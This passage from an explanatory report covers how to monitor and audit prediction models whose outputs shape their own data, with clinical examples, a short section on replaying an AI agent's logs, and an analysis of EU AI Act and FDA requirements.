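Suppose untreated patients arrive one at a time, each with a predicted risk of 30%. A patient without the complication adds 0.3 to a running sum, and a patient with it subtracts 0.7. As long as the prediction is right, chance moves the sum up and down, but it has no trend. If the true risk falls to 20%, the sum rises by an average of 0.1 per patient, or 20 after 200 patients. Chance alone would typically move it by about 6 over the same period. Because nobody knows when a change began, the procedure computes the sum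 from every possible starting date and raises an alarm when the largest sum exceeds a limit.

*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) proves that a version of this procedure can work on untreated patients alone if it checks calibration instead of an average such as the AUROC. One of two conditions must hold. The first, described above, is that treatment is unrelated to risk among patients with the same score and the same values of any other recorded factors. The second, weaker condition allows doctors to choose treatment based on unrecorded factors, as long as the resulting bias stays constant. If the rate among untreated patients is always 8 points too low, as when the observed rate was 22% and the true rate was 30%, a rise from 22% to 27% still correctly indicates a rise of 5 points.

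Simulations by Feng and colleagues show that doctors' trust in a predictor can hide its failure. When doctors treated nearly everyone with a score above 50%, and risk changed most among those patients, alarms came much later because hardly any of the affected patients remained untreated. Trust made little difference when the change was as large among low-risk patients. Hospitals should therefore consider in advance where a change is likely. If it is likely among patients doctors almost always treat, monitoring only untreated patients may not be enough. For such cases, they mention withholding recommendations at random where that is ethical.

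They also applied the procedure to past records of 2,434 surgical patients, using a predictor of nausea after anaesthesia. Monitoring started in December 2019, the sum began to rise in May 2020, and the alarm came late that year. The pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and the department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, so the alarm was plausible, but it didn't identify the cause. In a second run, they retrained the predictor after every ten patients and found no loss of calibration. Its AUROC was only 0.63, however, so a predictor can pass this monitoring and still be of little use.

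In the second run, 40% of the cases were used for retraining and the other 60% for monitoring. The two sets must be separate because a predictor that has learned from a patient's outcome can't be tested fairly on it. Retraining also interferes with monitoring. In one simulation, it delayed the typical alarm by 80 cases because the predictor was partly adapting to the change that the monitor was meant to detect.

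### Which failure to look for

In their 2023 study, Feng and colleagues compared three definitions of failure for the predictor of hospital returns, all stated in terms of what would happen under each treatment:

- The share of correct predictions, positive or negative, falls below a limit on average.
- It falls below a limit in a group chosen beforehand.
- The predicted risks become overconfident in any group, meaning too close to 0% or 100%.

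The first is the easiest to explain to a hospital board, but good results for some patients can hide bad results for others. The third is the strictest. It needs no propensity weights because it compares each patient's outcome with the prediction for the treatment the patient received, so the predictor must give a separate risk for each treatment.

The researchers simulated twelve kinds of deterioration and tested each definition on ordinary records and on data from randomised treatment. They also tested a naive monitor that ignored the effect of treatment. This monitor detected deterioration fastest when risk changed for everybody, but was among the slowest in other cases. Its speed was partly for the wrong reason, because its measure had already dropped when the predictor was launched. Among the methods that accounted for treatment, the third definition consistently detected deterioration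 best.

Randomised data sped up detection when the change affected patients with a follow-up appointment, but slowed it when the change affected patients without one, because randomisation left fewer patients in that group. Feng and colleagues conclude that for this predictor, the third definition with ordinary records is a reasonable choice. That would spare the hospital a trial, but the simulated doctors based their decisions only on recorded information. Real doctors also see the patient, so before relying on the method, a hospital should test it on simulated data in which doctors also use unrecorded information.

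Ansari and colleagues add that both monitoring methods detect a change but don't measure its size, so a hospital that gets an alarm still needs to estimate how far performance has fallen. Because outcomes can also arrive late, *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests watching an earlier one as a warning, such as survival to day 5 for a predictor of survival to day 30. Treatment can affect the earlier outcome just as much, so that outcome should get the same correction.

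### Changing the world and learning from it

The more often doctors act on a predictor, the less evidence their records contain about what would have happened without treatment. If they treat 80% of 1,000 flagged patients, the 200 untreated patients can be used to estimate the untreated risk to within about 6 percentage points. The margin grows to about 13 points if doctors treat 95%, which leaves 50 untreated patients, and to about 28 points if they treat 99%, which leaves 10.

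*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this trade-off. It gives an upper limit on a model's error across a whole population after training on a sample whose members have reacted to its predictions. One part of the limit shrinks as the sample grows, and another rises with m/n, the share of cases that changed. If this share stays constant, more data doesn't remove the second part. In the worst case, people in the sample act as the model predicted while everybody else does the opposite, so the model looks best on the data it has and fails elsewhere.

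German records of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012 illustrate the limit. Within 14 days, at least one recorded feature had changed for 1,816 of them (3%). With 95% probability, the model's log loss on the population would exceed its loss on the sample by at most 0.30, of which 0.29 came from the changed cases. That guarantee is weak, since a model that gives every case a 50% chance has a log loss of only 0.69. It also provides little evidence of the employment agency's actual influence, because the records contain no predictions and people's circumstances change for many reasons.

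The researchers recommend using the first model, trained before anyone reacted, for new cases and using later data to estimate how many people will react. This gives the strongest guarantee when only the predictions change the population. If risks also drift for outside reasons, as Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues assume, the first model gradually goes out of date. A holdout helps with both reactions and drift because it supplies recent cases that the predictions have not altered.

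### Triggers fixed in advance

People who decide what counts as failure after seeing a result can find a reason to keep using the predictor. In an example from *SMART*, a template for documenting clinical AI, the triggers are set in advance. Staff review the predictor every quarter and revalidate it if the outcome's frequency shifts by more than 10% or the AUROC falls below 0.72.

If a predictor prompts effective treatment, its success could set off both triggers. Validating it again does no harm in itself, but a new test on the same kind of records would repeat the error and could lead the hospital to withdraw a useful predictor, which is the danger van Amsterdam and colleagues describe.

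Triggers should therefore use the quantities chosen in the second step, and each should lead to a specific action. In the example, the hospital could suspend alerts for a group of patients if the whole margin of error for that group's held-out patients lies below the threshold of 20%. If the held-out patients have the predicted risk but patients with alerts do no better, the predictor is sound, and the hospital should examine the treatment or the staff's response. If an input drifts, as LDH did, engineers should correct it before they consider retraining. When they retrain, they should use held-out cases or corrected outcomes.

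### When alerts shape the label

The 2026 evaluation of Epic's sepsis model by Wong and colleagues shows why an audit should start with the diagram. The new version was sending live alerts at all four health systems, while the old one ran silently. The sepsis label requires signs of organ failure, a culture and antibiotics. An alert can prompt the culture and antibiotics, so the diagram needs an arrow from the alert to the label.

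Suppose the model flags 1,000 patients, of whom 130 would meet the sepsis definition without an alert. If alerts lead doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for another 50, whose organ failure has a different cause, those patients also meet the definition. The share of correct alerts then rises from 13% to 18%, although the model predicts no better. Research cited in Feng and colleagues' 2022 study found that alerts from another sepsis system, TREWS, made doctors more likely to order antibiotics and quicker to do so.

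The bias could also make the predictor look less accurate than it is. If an alert brings treatment early enough to prevent organ failure, the patient never meets the definition of the predicted condition, and the evaluation counts a successful warning as a false alarm.

Wong and colleagues acknowledge that live alerts may have inflated the measured accuracy, but offer two reassurances. First, sepsis was about as frequent after the launch as before. However, alerts can change which patients are found to have sepsis without changing the total. If 60 of 100 cases were among flagged patients, and alerts led staff to find ten more there and ten fewer elsewhere, the model's sensitivity would rise from 60% to 70% while the total stayed at 100. Second, the hospitals had already used alerts from the old version and changed nothing else in their routine. This makes a sudden change in behaviour less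 likely, but it also means that alerts were already influencing the label in the period the earlier figures cover.

Another problem with comparing the versions is that only the new version's alerts could prompt orders, so any extra labels would go mainly to patients it had flagged, which favours it over the silent version. The warning time before the first order is biased in the same way. If an alert at 10:00 prompts a culture at 10:30, the evaluation records a warning half an hour before the doctor's suspicion, although the alert caused the suspicion. The study gives no way of measuring either effect, though they may account for only a small part of the new version's lead.

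The researchers considered running both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts. A fairer comparison was still possible in principle, because both versions were already computing scores. A hospital could randomly assign one version to send the alerts in each ward, so that every ward would still have an alert system. Doctors who didn't know the scores could then review a random sample of records, including those of patients who had no alert and no antibiotics, and judge who had sepsis.

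Deaths would be a better measure of benefit, since ordering a culture can't add to the death count. But a trial would need about 13,500 sepsis patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 10% to 9%, and this study had 7,401 in total. A trial that measured time to the first effective antibiotic would need fewer patients, but it could show only that staff acted sooner.

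### Replaying an agent's history

A fixed log isn't enough to audit an agent, because the auditor often needs to find out whether the agent's own earlier actions misled it. An auditor can test this by replaying a recorded run with a past action changed and all outside inputs kept the same. Sinha and colleagues did this on a small scale by replacing models' earlier answers with wrong ones.

Suppose a coding agent guessed that file A was causing a crash, and later had to choose a file to edit. The auditor prepares three versions of the history up to that choice. All three contain the same error messages, but one has the original guess, one has a guess of file B, and one has no guess. If the agent edits file A in 70 of 100 replays after guessing A, but in 40 of 100 after guessing B, the guess itself affects the agent's choice. The margin of error for this 30-point difference is about 13 points.

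It can be sensible for an agent to give some weight to its earlier guess, because the guess may summarise reasoning that the software has since deleted. To check, the auditor can add a version of the test in which the history states that a coin toss chose the file. If the agent still favours that file, it is treating an uninformative action as evidence.

Replaying the log works only up to the point where the altered action would have changed what happened next. If the agent had edited a different file, for example, the recorded test results would no longer apply. The auditor then has to restore a saved copy of the environment and let the agent continue from there, so the log should include these copies as well as the text. If an action can't be repeated safely, such as sending a message to a customer, the auditor has to simulate the recipient.

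Running many replays produces more output than people can read, so auditors may want another model to judge it. If that judge also decides which outputs reach users, it is a predictor that drives actions and needs its own audit. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends regularly testing such a judge on a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already labelled, to detect whether it has changed. Clinicians should also review new cases, some chosen at random and some for their high risk, to check whether the judge's verdicts are still right. These cases should include outputs that the judge rejected. Clinicians should look for harm directly as well as checking whether they agree with the judge, because its instructions may not cover some harms.

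## What regulators require for systems that learn from their own effects

The law determines whether a hospital or a bank has to audit its predictor. The European Union's AI Act mentions feedback loops. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software, and is still deciding how manufacturers should monitor AI after release. In both jurisdictions, the key question is whether companies must show that their scores are accurate or that acting on the scores helps people.

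### Systems that keep learning

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to high-risk systems. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that already need an independent assessment under other EU law, as many medical devices do. The others belong to eight areas listed in Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. The provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, has the main duties, while the deployer, which uses it, has lighter ones.

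*Article 15*, on the European Commission's website, requires providers to limit feedback loops in high-risk systems "that continue to learn" after release. Providers must design these systems to eliminate the risk that biased outputs affect later inputs, or reduce it "as far as possible", and must address any such loops with "appropriate mitigation measures".

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of families. *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems* (Deman, 2026) describes a self-learning system that the authorities introduced in 2013 to detect errors and fraud, which gave higher risk scores to people who were not Dutch citizens. If officials investigate mainly families with high scores, a system that learns from the results can reinforce those scores, as in predictive policing. Article 15 would require the provider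 of such a system to prevent or reduce this effect.

However, a feedback loop can occur even if the model doesn't learn. When software orders antibiotics because of a sepsis score and the order raises the score, an output has influenced a later input, which is how the Act describes a feedback loop. But the duty doesn't apply if the model's weights are fixed, even when its alerts change which patients get treatment and therefore change the hospital's records.

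Another sentence in Article 15 does cover fixed models. It requires all high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, including those from interaction with people or other systems. A regulator might apply this requirement to the antibiotics example, but it doesn't explicitly cover effects on later data.

It is also unclear what counts as continuing to learn. A system that updates itself after every case clearly counts, but a predictor that engineers retrain every quarter and release as a new version might not, even though its scores can shape its training data in the same way.

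### Examining the data

The European Commission's text of *Article 10* covers part of this gap, because it applies whether or not a system keeps learning. Providers must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause illegal discrimination, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". They must also take measures against any biases they find. A company that trains the second version of a sepsis predictor on records shaped by the first version's alerts therefore has to examine those records. *Recital 67*, part of the Act's explanatory text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says such biases tend to "gradually increase" and amplify existing discrimination.

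Two other parts of Article 10 are relevant to faults that can arise without a feedback loop. Providers must consider their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". For the predictor that used medical spending as its label, these would include the assumption that spending reflects need. Providers must also identify gaps in the data that prevent them from complying with the Act. The tumour centre's lack of untreated patients could be such a gap.

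These duties concern the data that providers use to build and test a system. Their weakness is that, if nobody retrains the model, a provider could finish its examination before the system has affected any data.

Deployers are often better placed to find a feedback loop because they hold the records of what staff did after seeing a score. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to let deployers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, under strict conditions to look for bias. It again specifically mentions cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, but states that the permission "does not create any obligation" to look for bias.

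### Monitoring after release

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 72*, providers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse data on their systems' performance "throughout their lifetime" so that they can check whether the systems still meet the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Recital 155* describes this monitoring as key to handling risks from systems that continue to learn, but the duty also covers fixed models. This monitoring is therefore the best chance of detecting a feedback loop that develops after release.

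An exception covers "sensitive operational data" of police forces and other law-enforcement authorities. If patrol records count as such data, a provider might not see how often officers visited each area, information that the correction for runaway patrols requires.

The table shows how the three duties apply to different kinds of system once they take effect:

| System | Limit feedback loops (Article 15) | Examine data for bias (Article 10) | Monitor after release (Article 72) |
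|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk, updates itself during use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| High-risk, retrained from time to time | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| High-risk, never retrained | No | Yes, but mainly before release | Yes |
| High-risk, released before the deadline and not significantly redesigned | No | No | No |
| Not high-risk | No | No | No |

The last row includes content moderation systems, which Deman notes are outside Annex III even though they can affect fundamental rights. The three duties would therefore not apply to a toxicity filter that penalises people for mentioning their religion. A system within one of the eight areas can also be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. This exemption doesn't cover systems that profile individuals.

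### The new dates

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties for high-risk systems were due to start. It postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the areas in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. A bank's credit score would have to meet them eight months before a hospital's sepsis alert that counts as a high-risk medical device. The stated reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

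The amendment didn't postpone the monitoring duty in Article 72, but it did postpone the requirements whose compliance the monitoring is meant to check. The rules that classify systems as high-risk are delayed too, so the duty will probably have little effect before the new dates.

Older systems are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A company that has sold one copy before the deadline can keep selling others of the same type and model, which gives it a reason to leave an old predictor unchanged. It is unclear whether retraining alone counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

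Some duties may also be reduced. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit the Act's requirements for products because other EU law already gives equal protection. These products could include medical devices.

### How well the Act covers feedback loops

In a student thesis published in August 2026 in the joint working paper series of Stanford and the University of Vienna, Deman treats Articles 10 and 15 as complementary. Article 10 addresses bias in a system's inputs, while Article 15's rule on feedback loops is meant to stop the system's outputs from creating an "echo chamber". Deman criticises the phrase "as far as possible" as vague, and no court has yet clarified it.

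She concludes that the Act at least partly addresses every source of bias she examined except "emergent bias", which arises when several AI systems interact. This seems to overstate the Act's coverage of feedback loops, because the only duty to limit them leaves out fixed models. It also seems to overlook Article 72, which requires monitoring to include, where relevant, "an analysis of the interaction with other AI systems".

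Her broader argument helps explain the gap. The EU based the Act on its power to regulate the internal market, so the Act relies on the tools of product safety law. These work best for technical properties that a company can measure in its product. The effect of a score also depends on what doctors or officials do with it, so a company can't determine that effect by testing the product alone.

### The FDA's unfinished guidance

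In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI in medical devices. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the draft recommends manufacturers manage risks over the whole life of a product. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explains that it covers design, development, deployment and maintenance, and what to submit when seeking permission to sell a device. Like other FDA guidance, it is not binding.

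The final version had apparently not appeared by early December 2026. MedTech Dive reported that Michelle Tarver, head of the FDA's device centre, said in April that the agency still planned to issue it. An FDA agenda includes it on the "B-list" of lower priorities. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is again among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

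The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans that let a manufacturer get advance approval for specified changes to an AI device, such as retraining. These plans are convenient when a predictor needs regular updates, but an approved update could still train the predictor on records that its own alerts have distorted.

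In September 2025, the FDA also asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in everyday use. The professional society RAPS reports in *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* that the agency wanted methods for detecting performance drift, including changes in a system's inputs and outputs. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked similar questions about risk assessment, testing before release and monitoring afterwards for generative AI.

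### Industry's reply

Manufacturers answered that existing rules are enough. The trade association AdvaMed urged the FDA "not to build new postmarket frameworks uniquely for AI". Another association, MDMA, noted that all device makers must already monitor feedback, handle complaints, deal with faulty products and make improvements. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, added that manufacturers already collect device logs and complaints.

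The American Hospital Association disagreed in part, telling the FDA that the system for reporting harm has categories for malfunctions, injuries and deaths, but none for risks specific to AI. It wants the agency to update the system to help counter bias, made-up outputs and declining performance. According to RAPS, the association counted more than 1,240 AI devices with FDA approval, most from the past three years.

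Complaints are a poor way to find the failures that feedback loops cause. If a predictor gives an asthma patient with pneumonia a low risk score and the hospital sends the patient home, the doctor has no obvious reason to report a fault. If the patient later dies, the death may look like an ordinary result of pneumonia. Device logs help only if the manufacturer can link them to what doctors did next, and that information is usually in the hospital's records.

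Ordinary performance monitoring can lead a manufacturer to remove alerts that protect patients. As in the audit example, the manufacturer could mistake successful treatment for a failure of the predictor and retrain the predictor on the new records, while following its quality procedures correctly.

Still, industry is partly right about the framework. Manufacturers could include a log of treatments or a randomised holdout in an existing quality system, so the FDA might not need new institutions to require either. Manufacturers lack a clear statement of which quantity to measure. The Health Innovation Alliance, one of the groups opposed to new rules, accepts mandatory studies after release for high-risk devices, and such a study could measure whether alerts help.

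Predictors may need different rules when the hospital that uses them also built them. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He argues that the law should regulate these models, but not as commercial devices. These centres control both the alerts and the patient records, so they could measure effects more easily than an outside manufacturer.

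### Accuracy or effect

The EU's clearest numerical requirement is in Article 15, under which providers must state a system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in its instructions. In the tumour example, the new rule caused extra deaths but raised the AUROC, so a provider could truthfully report the higher figure.

Other parts of the Act come closer to requiring evidence of effects. Providers must identify risks to health and safety, reduce them to an acceptable level, and update this assessment with monitoring data. A provider that learned of the extra deaths would have to respond. But the Act doesn't specify a comparison that would reveal them, such as one between outcomes with and without the predictor.

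The evidence a provider needs also depends on how it describes its product, because the Act defines performance as the ability to achieve the intended purpose. Evidence of accuracy could be enough if the stated purpose is to estimate the risk of sepsis, but the provider would need evidence about deaths if the stated purpose is to reduce deaths from sepsis. Providers therefore have an incentive to choose the narrower description.

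American law requires medical devices to be safe and effective. Manufacturers of software that predicts or diagnoses usually meet this requirement by showing that the output is correct, although the wording seems to demand evidence of benefit. The FDA's request for comments also focused on performance and drift, but commenters could propose better measures.

Both regimes therefore require or encourage evidence of accuracy more clearly than evidence of what happens when people act on a score. The FDA could change this in its final guidance, and the Commission could do so in its guidance on monitoring plans, which it must publish, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. Either could tell companies to record what staff did after each score and, where ethical, to compare outcomes with cases in which nobody saw the score. For systems in the Annex III areas, the duties begin only three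 months after the Commission's deadline, so a provider that waits for the template will have little time for a silent run before release.
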